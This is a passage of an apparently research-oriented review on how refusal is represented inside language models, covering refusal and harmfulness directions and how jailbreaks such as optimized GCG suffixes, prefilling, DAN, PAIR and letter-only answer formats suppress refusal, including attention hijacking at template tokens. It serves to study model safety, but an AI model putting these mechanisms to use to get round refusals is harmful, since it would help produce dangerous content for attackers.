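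Wollschläger and colleagues were aware that right angles prove little. They found a direction perpendicular to the difference of means and removed each of the two in turn. In both cases, the other became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between mix the two. They therefore defined a stricter condition. Two directions $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ and $\boldsymbol{\kappa}$ are *representationally independent* if removing one does not change how strongly the other appears in the residual stream, at any of the layers considered:

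$$\cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}, \boldsymbol{\lambda}) = \cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{\text{without } \boldsymbol{\kappa}}, \boldsymbol{\lambda}) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}, \boldsymbol{\kappa}) = \cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{\text{without } \boldsymbol{\lambda}}, \boldsymbol{\kappa})$$

Neither axis in the example is independent of $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ in this sense, because removing either one lowers the component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$.

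The researchers still found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference of means and of each other. Each new direction worked less well than the one before, but all did much better than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate rose with each additional direction removed, and removing four or more together worked better than removing the difference of means. Combining differences of means from several layers brought no such gain. These results are much stronger evidence of separate mechanisms than the cones are.

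The researchers trained all the directions on the same target answers, which they had produced by adding or removing the difference of means. They were therefore searching for new ways to reproduce the effects of the old direction, and may have missed mechanisms that work differently. They partly acknowledge this weakness.

Experiments on other parts of the network also point to redundancy. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods of choosing which neurons to edit to make a model refuse. In all four models, the two selections overlapped by only 3–6%, yet both edits worked. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) measured how much of the network is needed to reproduce the effect of adding a refusal direction. Depending on the model, 28–48% of the components reproduced 88–101% of the effect. The remaining components produced little of the effect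 in two of the four models, but 17.8% of it in Mistral-3.2-Small and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B, so the degree of redundancy seems to vary by model.

### Different reasons to refuse

The studies so far treat refusal as the response to a harmful request. Chat models also decline questions that are missing information, ask for something the models can't do, or assume they have a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 such sets of requests in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

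In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4–0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety and content policy were more similar to each other than to directions for missing information or missing abilities.

Adding the directions nevertheless had very similar effects. The researchers built a test set of 200 prompts on which each unmodified model refused exactly half of what it should refuse and half of what it should answer. In Gemma, adding any of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. The refusals differed in style. The direction for questions that treat the model as human produced refusals about not being human, the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced warnings about harm and illegality. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as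 a single control for whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how it refuses.

I think the similar rates are only weak evidence of a single mechanism. The researchers chose strengths high enough to make the models refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts, and at those strengths the models refused nearly everything, including the harmless prompts. Several separate mechanisms would look the same if each were pushed to its limit. Also, when two directions have a cosine of 0.5, a push along one is also a push half as large along the other. The rates weren't all similar, either. The direction for incomplete requests raised correct refusals to only 65% in Llama-3-8B and left them unchanged at 50% in Qwen-7B.

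The directions differ more clearly when they are removed. Joad and colleagues report that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on most safety requests. The models still refused about 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities, so not all refusals require the safety direction.

In a pooled test, however, removing the safety direction reversed only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama-3 and 1.8% in Gemma. Removing it had nearly eliminated safety refusals, so the Gemma figure is hard to explain unless the pool contained very few of them. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets reversed 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1% respectively. The mixed direction is still a single direction, so this result supports the 2024 account more than the paper's title suggests. Much of refusal may depend on one shared direction that is hard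 to estimate well from harmful requests alone.

Joad and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to explain the overlap. These are separately trained networks that rewrite a residual stream vector as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active in many kinds of refusal, while others were active in only one or two and matched a particular style or subject. On this account, the 11 directions are different mixtures of features with a shared core.

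Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied the difference between deciding to refuse and wording the refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, they compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its system message. The directions for these two kinds of request were about 75° apart. They then added the harm direction while the model responded to questions about itself, which it already refused. Words about harm and danger rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave between 1.13 and 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time. The test used only ten prompts, but the responses to all ten shifted toward harm-related wording.

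Khindkar and Povarova also removed features associated with each direction. Removing the features for harm lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left it at 100% on questions about the model. Removing the other set lowered the refusal rate on questions about the model to 35%, and on harmful requests only to 95%. Because they counted refusals by phrasing, these rates are weaker evidence of two separate mechanisms than they seem. When a judge model assessed the answers, most of the drop on questions about the model turned out to be evasive answers replacing formal refusals, and the model disclosed little more than before.

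*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar pattern for refusals due to missing knowledge. Adding either the knowledge direction or the safety direction generally increased refusal, most strongly in Llama models, but the choice of direction affected the reason the model gave for refusing.

### Whether the unmodified model uses the direction

Some evidence that models normally use the refusal direction doesn't depend on interventions. In ordinary runs, harmful requests have a much larger component along the direction than harmless ones, and at least one adversarial suffix that stops refusal also reduces this component. But the first finding is partly true by construction, because the direction is the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. Harmful requests must therefore have a larger component along it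 on average, at least on the data and at the layer used to compute it, even if the model uses some other signal to decide whether to refuse.

Removal doesn't settle whether there is only one refusal direction either, because a network can respond to the loss of one part by using another. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for sets of features whose removal makes the model answer harmful requests. They started from features close to the refusal direction and narrowed them down to 2,538 in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Of these, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama were inactive on the requests for which they seemed to matter. When the researchers removed only the active features, successful jailbreaks fell from roughly 600 of 861 requests to 372 in Llama, and from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma.

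Prakash and colleagues explain the inactive features as backups, which switch on only when the features that normally produce refusal are removed. If so, a removal experiment would lead researchers to count the backups as part of the refusal mechanism, although the unmodified model doesn't use them on these requests. It could also make a direction look unimportant when the model normally relies on it, because a backup takes over. The refusals that survived removal in Qwen 3 8B are therefore evidence that the model can refuse without the removed direction, but not that it normally does.

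Addition has a different problem, which Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, state mathematically. For small changes, adding a vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the residual stream changes the model's output scores by about $J\mathbf{v}$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the residual stream. If $J\mathbf{v}_0 = \mathbf{0}$ for some other vector $\mathbf{v}_0$, then

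$$J(\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{v}_0) = J\mathbf{v}$$

and the two vectors $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{v}_0$ have the same effect while pointing in different directions. An experimenter who looks only at the output can't tell which of them, if either, the model uses.

Their experiments covered traits such as formality and sentiment, not refusal, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. In one case, two sentiment vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54) had nearly the same measured effect. This may show that many vectors are equivalent, or that neither vector did much. The mathematical point holds either way, and it is also why *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) makes only a limited claim about its own direction, which increased refusals in all 21 of its comparisons on models that read images. The paper describes the result as "causal control under the tested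 perturbation", not as proof that the unmodified model works that way.

Wollschläger and colleagues tried to show that a prompt can weaken one of their independent directions in the model's activations. They ran a suffix search with an extra term that rewarded weakening this direction, and the resulting suffixes did weaken it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time. The direction is therefore not just an artifact of editing the residual stream. But because the search rewarded weakening the direction, the result can't show that the model relies on it when it reads an ordinary harmful request.

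A better test of the direction's role in normal use would compare equally harmful requests that the model refuses and answers, without any intervention. If the component along the direction predicted which requests the model refused, it would track something closer to the decision to refuse. If the component were equally high for both groups, the direction would more likely represent the harm in the request.

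## Recognizing harm versus refusing to help

Recognizing that a request is harmful and refusing to answer it may be separate processes in a model. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) calls them harmfulness recognition and refusal execution. Researchers can't separate the two using the refusal direction alone, because they usually compute it from harmful requests that the model also refuses. Since 2025, several studies have looked for a separate harmfulness direction that tracks whether the model recognizes a request as harmful, regardless of whether it refuses. If recognition and refusal are separate, a jailbreak can work either by hiding the harm from the model or by stopping a model that recognizes the harm from refusing.

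### One without the other

Prefilling, or writing the start of a model's answer for it, gives a simple case of a model recognizing harm without refusing. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the prefilled words can't change the vectors for the prompt. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports that prefilling Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers to 100 AdvBench requests with an agreeing opening cut its refusal rate from 100% to 3%. A linear classifier trained to tell harmful from harmless prompts by the vector at the last prompt token gave the answered requests an average score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless prompts.

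The opposite mistake is refusing a harmless request. XSTest is a set of test prompts that includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused 10.9% of the harmless prompts and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 9.1%. The model may have mistaken these prompts for harmful ones, or it may have recognized them as harmless and refused anyway. We have to look inside the model to find out which happened.

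### Two positions in the prompt

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models refused harmful requests much less often when they deleted the chat template tokens after the request. This led them to compare what Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 had computed at the last token of the request and at the last template token. The model has the same information about the request at both positions, since it has processed the whole request by then.

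They used plain requests, without jailbreaks, and averaged the residual stream vectors of the requests that the model handled correctly: harmful ones it refused ($\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{refused}}$) and harmless ones it answered ($\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{answered}}$). They could then score any other vector $\mathbf{h}$ by which average it resembled more:

$$s(\mathbf{h}) = \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{refused}}) - \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{answered}})$$

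The model's mistakes help distinguish positions that encode harm from those that encode refusal. If a position encodes harm, harmful requests should score high there even when the model answers them, and harmless requests should score low even when it refuses them. If the position encodes refusal, the pattern should be reversed. Zhao and colleagues found that the scores followed harm at the last token of the request and the model's behavior at the last template token. The last token of the request was the only position tested near the end of the prompt that fit the harm pattern in every model.

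The researchers defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between the harmful and harmless averages at that token. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Harmfulness directions also varied more between kinds of risk than refusal directions did, which makes sense if many kinds of harm lead to the same response.

Zhao and colleagues point out another possible explanation. The last template token may also encode harm, and the mistakes may be requests that the model misjudged. This is plausible, since a harmful request that a chat model answers without a jailbreak is probably borderline.

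### Asking the model about the harm

To test this explanation, the researchers added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. A model normally responds to a harmful request with words of refusal, but here the correct answer is a word of agreement. A direction that stands for harm should therefore push the model toward "Certainly", and one that stands for refusal should push it toward "No". The table shows the two examples that Zhao and colleagues use to explain the test.

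| Request | Unmodified model | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (added) | No (added) |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (reversed) | No (added) |

The bomb example is more informative than the cake example, where the answer "No" could mean that the refusal direction had no effect. In the bomb example, adding the refusal direction changed the answer and led the model to deny the harm, which is the opposite of what a harm signal should do. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests makes the models refuse them, so that direction doesn't just push the models toward words of agreement.

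A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by producing words with a negative meaning rather than a decision to decline. If so, the direction has more to do with the wording of the answer than its name suggests.

The test has had mixed results elsewhere. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgments. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a repeat that matched the size of the intervention and included random directions as a control. The causal evidence for a separate harmfulness direction is therefore weaker in Llama-3.1-8B.

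### Layers, responses and model families

As part of their work on a training method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, Chua and colleagues measured both in more models and at more positions. They used 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, taking the harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and the refusal direction from the template tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in layers 20 to 28. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their cosine similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 in most layers.

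Low cosines like these are weaker evidence of two separate concepts than they seem, because the directions come from different token positions. A network may represent the same concept differently at a word of the request than at a template token. Chua and colleagues also computed both directions from the model's answers. In Qwen, the harmfulness direction from the prompt and the one from the answer had a cosine of only 0.19 at layer 12 and 0.31 at layer 27. Since the direction for a single concept can differ this much between positions, the low cosines between harm and refusal are not so remarkable. Reblitz-Richardson also found that position mattered in GPT-OSS-20B, where the harm and refusal directions had a cosine of 0.977 when he took both from the end of the request, but 0.16 when he took the refusal direction from a later position.

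For the answers, Chua and colleagues averaged the residual stream over the first 32 tokens. Let $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmful}}$, $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{benign}}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{refusal}}$ be the averages for harmful answers, harmless answers and refusals. Before scaling to length 1, the two directions are

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{harm}} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{benign}}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{ref}} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{refusal}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmful}}$$

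These two directions come from the same positions, so comparing them is fairer. At layer 27, their cosine similarity was 0.27 in Llama but 0.69 in Qwen. In Qwen, harmless answers, harmful answers and refusals therefore lie roughly along one line, in that order, which looks more like one scale than two separate concepts.

The researchers extended the measurements to Mistral-7B, Phi-3-14B and Gemma-2-9B and report that harm and refusal separate in the answers of all five model families. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.69 in Qwen. They also describe Qwen's two prompt directions as among the more entangled of the five, although they earlier called these directions decoupled in most layers. The paper's clearest evidence for two separate directions comes from Llama.

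Chua and colleagues concluded from the measurements on answers that a model recognizes harmful content while writing it, even if it had not recognized the request as harmful. The harm signal does rise during such answers, but the direction contrasts harmful text with harmless text, so the rise may reflect the content the model is producing rather than any judgment about it. Producing harmful content and judging it can be separated, since *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that pruning the weights a model needs to write harmful answers left its ability to detect and explain harm intact.

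### From harm features to refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how one signal affects the other. Like Joad and colleagues, they used sparse autoencoders to split residual stream vectors into features. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they found the features that most affected refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They classed the features shared by all seven categories as refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and the rest as harm features.

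They then reversed and amplified the harm features, and the activity of the refusal features at the template tokens fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to a random set of features 100 times as large lowered it by 5% and 19%. The probability of opening with "I", as in "I cannot", fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Harm features therefore feed into refusal features, as expected if recognizing harm leads to refusal. However, the intervention was much stronger than switching the harm features off, so it may overstate how much refusal normally depends on them. In a separate test on Llama, suppressing the harm features did little to stop refusals when the refusal features were held at their original values, so the harm features in Llama seem to act mainly through the refusal features.

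The study is weaker evidence that the two kinds of feature are separate. The researchers only considered features close to the refusal direction, so they would have missed a harm signal at right angles to it. They also counted a feature as "harm" because some categories didn't share it, though no one had shown that it represents harm.

### When the answer has to be a letter

Changing the format of a request can lower refusal without disguising its subject. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked the questions once with the options and an instruction to answer with a single letter, and once as open questions. The models almost never refused in the multiple-choice format, even on questions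 they usually refused in the open format. They answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest.

On questions that Llama usually refused in the open format, the cosine between the residual stream and the refusal direction at layer 11 was 0.11–0.12 in that format. With the options and the letter instruction, it fell to about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. In Qwen, the difference was small and noisy.

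The researchers then varied the parts of the multiple-choice prompt. Llama's probability of starting with "I", its usual first word in a refusal, fell from about 0.5 when the prompt contained only the question and the options to about 0.05 when they added the instruction to give only a letter. Telling the model that this was a multiple-choice question had much less effect. So the demand for a particular kind of answer stops the refusal, rather than the list of options. They measured only the first word, so it is less certain that the instruction also causes the drop in the refusal direction.

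Epifantsev and colleagues propose that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When they switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to producing the letter in Llama, the probability of a refusal rose only from under 0.01 to about 0.05, so most of the refusal didn't come back. Switching off random heads had almost no effect. Activity along the refusal direction is also already low at layer 11, before the choice of letter is settled around layers 15 to 18 and before these heads, which are in roughly the last quarter of the network. Competition from the letter may suppress the words of a refusal, but it can't explain the earlier drop.

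The experiment didn't measure the harmfulness direction. The correct answers show that Llama could interpret the questions and had learned the hazardous facts, but a model can retrieve a fact without representing the question as dangerous. The result is equally consistent with Llama recognizing the harm without refusing and with it treating the questions as a harmless exam.

### What this would mean for targets based on openings

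Suppose that successful attacks lower the refusal signal and leave the harm signal alone. An attack that aims for an agreeing opening would then work on the connection between recognition and response, and its success would tell us little about whether the model can recognize harm. As a rough sketch, let $m(a)$ be the strength of the harm signal for prompt $a$ and $r(a)$ the strength of the refusal signal:

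$$r(a) = k(a)\, m(a) + c(a)$$

Here $k$ is how strongly recognizing harm contributes to refusal, and $c$ is everything else in the prompt that pushes toward or away from refusal. A search for prompts that make the model begin its reply by agreeing scores better whenever refusal, $r$, falls. If $r$ falls while recognition, $m$, stays the same, then $k$ or $c$ must have changed. We can't tell which from $m$ and $r$ alone, so we wouldn't know whether the model is ignoring the harm or something else is outweighing it.

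Some evidence supports the argument that recognizing harm and refusing are separate. Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was low overall for jailbreak prompts, while the harm signal stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests changed its harm signal very little. Chua and colleagues found the same separation in Llama-3.1-8B with DAN, a prompt that asks the model to play a character without restrictions.

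Prefilling can't change the harm signal or the refusal signal in the prompt, so it must act after both. The classifier in Kwon's experiment reads the last prompt token, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal rather than harm. Since Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all of these harmful requests without the attack, the classifier may have learned to detect a coming refusal. The experiment may therefore show a model complying even though both signals are intact.

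Another gap in the argument is that most of these attacks were not found by searching for text that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing. Chua and colleagues left out gradient-based attacks, and Yeo and colleagues could not get GCG to work on their two models. Separate measurements are needed to determine whether an optimized suffix leaves the harm signal unchanged.

### Attacks that disguise the request

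An attack can also lower $m$ by making the request look harmless. The table shows what happened to each signal in successful attacks. The first three rows, from Chua and colleagues, include PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request, and CodeAttack, which hides it in a programming task. The last two rows come from Yeo and colleagues, who used prompts from WildJailbreak that present harmful requests as innocent. They had GPT-4o make the intent explicit again and compared the two versions whenever the target model refused the explicit one.

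| Attack | Model | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Llama-3.1-8B | still high | suppressed |
| PAIR | Llama-3.1-8B | lower than for harmless prompts | still active |
| CodeAttack | Llama-3.1-8B | near zero | suppressed |
| WildJailbreak | Gemma-2-2B | 49% lower | 73% lower |
| WildJailbreak | Llama-3.1-8B | 10% lower | 40% lower |

The premise that attacks leave harm recognition intact holds well for DAN and fairly well for WildJailbreak on Llama. It fails for CodeAttack, and on Gemma about half of the harm signal disappears. Under PAIR, the model complied with the refusal signal active and the harm signal gone, the reverse of what the argument predicts. The pattern also depends on the model, since in Qwen-2.5-7B DAN and PAIR each left both signals at moderate to high levels.

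The older *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found evidence against the premise in Vicuna 13B, where various kinds of jailbreak made the vector at the end of the instruction much less similar to a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found evidence for the premise using a detector that flags a prompt if its vector at the last request token is closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one. On Qwen2, the detector correctly classified 75% of the prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe prompts. Recognition of harm seems to survive many persuasive rewrites, but far from all.

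The measured harm signal can fall even when the model still recognizes the harm, because a harmfulness direction can partly track the style of its training prompts. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a forum report, warns that such directions can rely on wording or structure rather than meaning. Kwon's classifier, trained on AdvBench, gave AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.97 but unsafe prompts from XSTest only 0.49. A disguised prompt might likewise score low because it isn't written like AdvBench. The result for PAIR looks suspicious for this reason. Its harm signal was most negative in the first few and last few layers, and in the first few layers the vector still depends mainly on the token itself, so the measurement there may reflect how the prompt ends more than what it asks for.

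### Whether refusal uses the harm signal

The argument also assumes that refusal normally depends on the signal researchers read out. A classifier can find information in the residual stream that the model never uses. If the harmfulness direction were unused, an attack could leave it unchanged and we would learn nothing about where refusal had failed.

Kwon tested this by adding a harm direction to the residual stream during the answer, with the prefilled opening still in place. Qwen2.5-1.5B went back to refusing 48% of the requests, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size. On new prompts the figures were 42% and 13%. With a weaker prefilled opening, the model refused 41 of 70 requests. The classifier scored a refused request higher than an answered one 63–72% of the time, depending on the layer (chance is 50%). Both results suggest that the model uses the signal, although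 a signal from the last prompt token may contain refusal as well as harm.

To measure how much refusal depends on the harm signal, Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of matched requests that call for opposite moral judgments, copied part of the model's internal activity from one to the other, and recorded how far the refusal signal moved. In OLMo-3-7B, copying only the component along a harm direction produced 33% of the effect of copying everything. Copying 16 directions of more general moral content produced 24%, although they produced 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgments. Refusal in this model therefore seems to use the harm signal and little of the model's other moral knowledge, and about two thirds of the effect on refusal comes from something other than the harm signal.

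He had only 42 pairs, and the 95% interval for his main comparison between refusal and judgment includes zero. OLMo-3 is also an odd model for this test, because it refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests in his set. In his comparison of four models, refusal in Llama-3.1-8B depended on much more than harm. The harm direction alone produced 59% of the effect, and the broader moral content produced 85%. A jailbreak that left Llama's harm signal intact could still have changed other information that refusal depends on.

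## What an optimized suffix changes inside the model

A search for an affirmative prefix checks only the model's output, so the suffix it finds could work in several ways. It might weaken the refusal signal, hide the harm in the request, or just make the word "Sure" more likely. Measurements inside the network show that optimized suffixes do weaken the refusal signal just before the answer begins. They also do more than produce the opening, since in Gemma2-2B they still help when the researcher has already written it into the answer. But when Cakar and colleagues searched directly for suffixes that weaken the refusal signal, they got almost no harmful answers.

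### The refusal direction under a suffix

Arditi and colleagues studied a single suffix that worked on many requests to Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused and ran each one alone, with the optimized suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the refusal direction at the last token before the answer. The similarity was high for the bare requests and stayed high with random suffixes, but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the optimized suffix. The random suffixes served as a control, because any string of nonsense might have disturbed the model enough to lower the similarity.

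Arditi and colleagues then looked for the source of the drop in the model's attention heads. Each layer has several heads, and each head weights information from earlier positions differently. They picked the eight heads that added most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. These heads normally attend to the request. When the optimized suffix was added, they attended to it instead and added much less to the refusal direction. On this account, the model refuses less because the heads that would contribute to refusal no longer pick up the harmful words. The researchers did not test whether redirecting attention to the request would restore refusal, and they call the analysis limited because it covers one suffix on one model.

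Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, provide the larger sample. They ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 JailbreakBench requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes on each of four models. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests for which they had not optimized it. For each pair, they computed how far the suffix pushed the residual stream away from refusal:

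$$\text{push} = \mathbf{r}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_{\text{request}} - \mathbf{r}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_{\text{request + suffix}}$$

They also measured how much the suffix changed the vector in directions perpendicular to $\mathbf{r}$, and how large the request's component along $\mathbf{r}$ was before they added the suffix. They then used a regression on all three quantities to predict which pairs would succeed. The table gives the regression coefficients as odds ratios. A value of 21 means that increasing the quantity by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by 21 when the other two are at their averages.

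| Model | Push away from refusal | Change in other directions | Request's own refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21 | 1.3 | 0.28 |
| Vicuna-13B | 32 | 0.46 | 0.008 |
| Llama-2-7B | 37 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.84 (not significant) |

The push was the best predictor of success on every model except Vicuna, where the request itself was a better predictor. Changes in other directions also predicted success on their own, but most of that effect disappeared once the regression included the push.

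This is much better evidence than one suffix on one model, but it is still a correlation. Every suffix was optimized to make the model agree, and whatever made agreement likely could also have lowered the refusal component as a side effect. Ball and colleagues also tried changing the component directly, by having Vicuna reword the requests. Rewordings with a larger refusal component were harder to jailbreak, as expected, but the correlation was only −0.18 on Llama-3.2-1B and −0.08 on Qwen2.5-3B.

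### Blocking and copying

Researchers have to interrupt a suffix's influence to find out which part of it matters. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) did this on Gemma2-2B in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, using 1,200 GCG suffixes and 741 harmful requests, which combine into nearly 900,000 prompts. The suffixes come from 300 searches and include intermediate versions, so they are not independent. The researchers scored the answers with a version of the StrongREJECT judge, counting scores of at least 0.65 as successes and those up to 0.35 as failures. Each search targeted a single request, yet most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%.

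The suffix comes between the request and the template tokens, so it can affect the answer through attention in two ways. The template tokens can attend to the suffix and carry its influence to the answer, or the answer tokens can attend to the suffix directly. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked one route at a time, in every layer. Blocking attention from the template tokens to the suffix undid nearly all of the successes, while blocking it from the opening of the answer undid only some.

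The first result is less surprising than it looks, because the model predicts the first token of its answer from the last template token. If the template tokens can't receive information from the suffix, the model has to begin as it would for the bare request, usually with a refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues recognized this problem and repeated the test with the start of the answer already fixed as spaces, punctuation, a second copy of the template tokens, or the word "Sure". Blocking the same route still made nearly all of the successful jailbreaks fail.

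The copying experiment tested whether the route through the template tokens is enough for a jailbreak. The researchers made 300 pairs of prompts with the same request but different suffixes, one that had worked and one that had failed. They copied what the attention layers added to the template tokens in the successful run into the failed run, without changing the failed run's text. Most of the failed jailbreaks then succeeded. Also copying what the layers added to the first few answer tokens raised the success rate slightly, and including later tokens made almost no further difference.

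In the repaired runs, the successful suffix was not in the prompt, so the answer could not attend to it. The template tokens must have carried most of what made the jailbreak work. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the mechanism shallow because it acts at a handful of positions just before the answer. However, the copied material includes everything that attention brought to those positions, from the request as well as the suffix, so the experiment doesn't show whether the suffix added something that produces compliance or kept out something that produces refusal.

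Copying also leaves open the simplest explanation, that the template tokens just make the model say "Sure" and the rest follows from that.

### When the opening is already in place

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this explanation by prefilling the answer with a full affirmative prefix, using AdvBench's own prefix for each of its requests and "Sure, here's" for the others. With the answer prefilled, most of the optimized suffixes still produced a higher success rate than a row of exclamation marks in their place. They would not have done so if their only effect were to make the opening likely.

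Blocking the route from the suffix to the template tokens still undid more than 60% of the successes for most suffixes, and no other route mattered as much. The suffix was therefore still acting through the template tokens, even though the opening no longer depended on them.

A plausible explanation is that the model keeps using the template tokens after the opening. It can still attend to them as it writes the rest of the response, and for an ordinary harmful request they carry a strong signal that the request is unsafe. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a linear classifier can easily read such a signal from the tokens that open the assistant's turn, in models including Llama, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek. Unlike prefilled text, the suffix comes before these tokens, so it can change the signal they carry. This would also help explain why Zhu and colleagues found that prefilling the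 exact prefix often failed.

The search rewarded only the opening, yet it found suffixes that also affected the rest of the answer. This makes sense if one internal state influences both. Changing the state that would otherwise produce a refusal may be the most effective way to make "Sure, here is" likely, and that change would also affect later tokens. But the target doesn't require this change, and a suffix can make the opening likely in other ways. In some of the failures in Ben-Tov and colleagues' data, the model began by agreeing and then refused.

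Under prefilling, a sizable share of the successes survived the blocking. For some of these requests, the prefix alone would probably have been enough, and in others the answer may have drawn on the suffix directly. The judge also scores how useful an answer is, so a success that blocking "undid" may have become a vague answer rather than a refusal. The blocking and copying results come from a single model with about 2 billion parameters.

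### How far the suffix dominates the template tokens

The eight heads in Qwen 1.8B turned from the request to the suffix. To measure such a shift across a whole layer, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the output of its attention by source. Let $\mathbf{y}_i$ be what the layer's attention brings from position $i$ to the last template token, and let $\mathbf{y}$ be the sum over all positions. The *dominance* of a group of tokens $\mathcal{T}$ is

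$$D_{\mathcal{T}} = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} \mathbf{y}_i\right)^{\top} \mathbf{y}}{\lVert \mathbf{y} \rVert^2}$$

The scores of all the positions add up to 1. For example, suppose the suffix contributes $(2, 2)$, the request contributes $(1, -2)$ and nothing else contributes. The total is $(3, 0)$, so the suffix has a dominance of $6/9$, or about 0.67, and the request has about 0.33. The second components cancel, so they don't affect either score.

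The researchers compared optimized suffixes with five other kinds of added text on 30 harmful requests. The other texts were random words or characters, irrelevant facts, instructions about style, instructions to begin with a greeting, and handwritten instructions to agree and cooperate. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the dominance of the optimized suffixes was more than 1.5 times that of any other kind. In successful attacks, the request itself had very little dominance. In one example about building a bomb, the request's contribution began to fade after about layer 7, and the suffix became dominant after layer 15.

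Suffixes with higher dominance also tend to jailbreak more requests. The rank correlation between dominance and the share of requests jailbroken was 0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma2-2B (350 suffixes) and 0.62 in layer 21 of Qwen2.5-1.5B (100 suffixes). The relationship was strongest in these layers and absent in Gemma's first and last layers. The most widely effective suffixes all had very high dominance. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers measured dominance only on prompts that the model had refused, so a suffix can dominate the template tokens and still fail.

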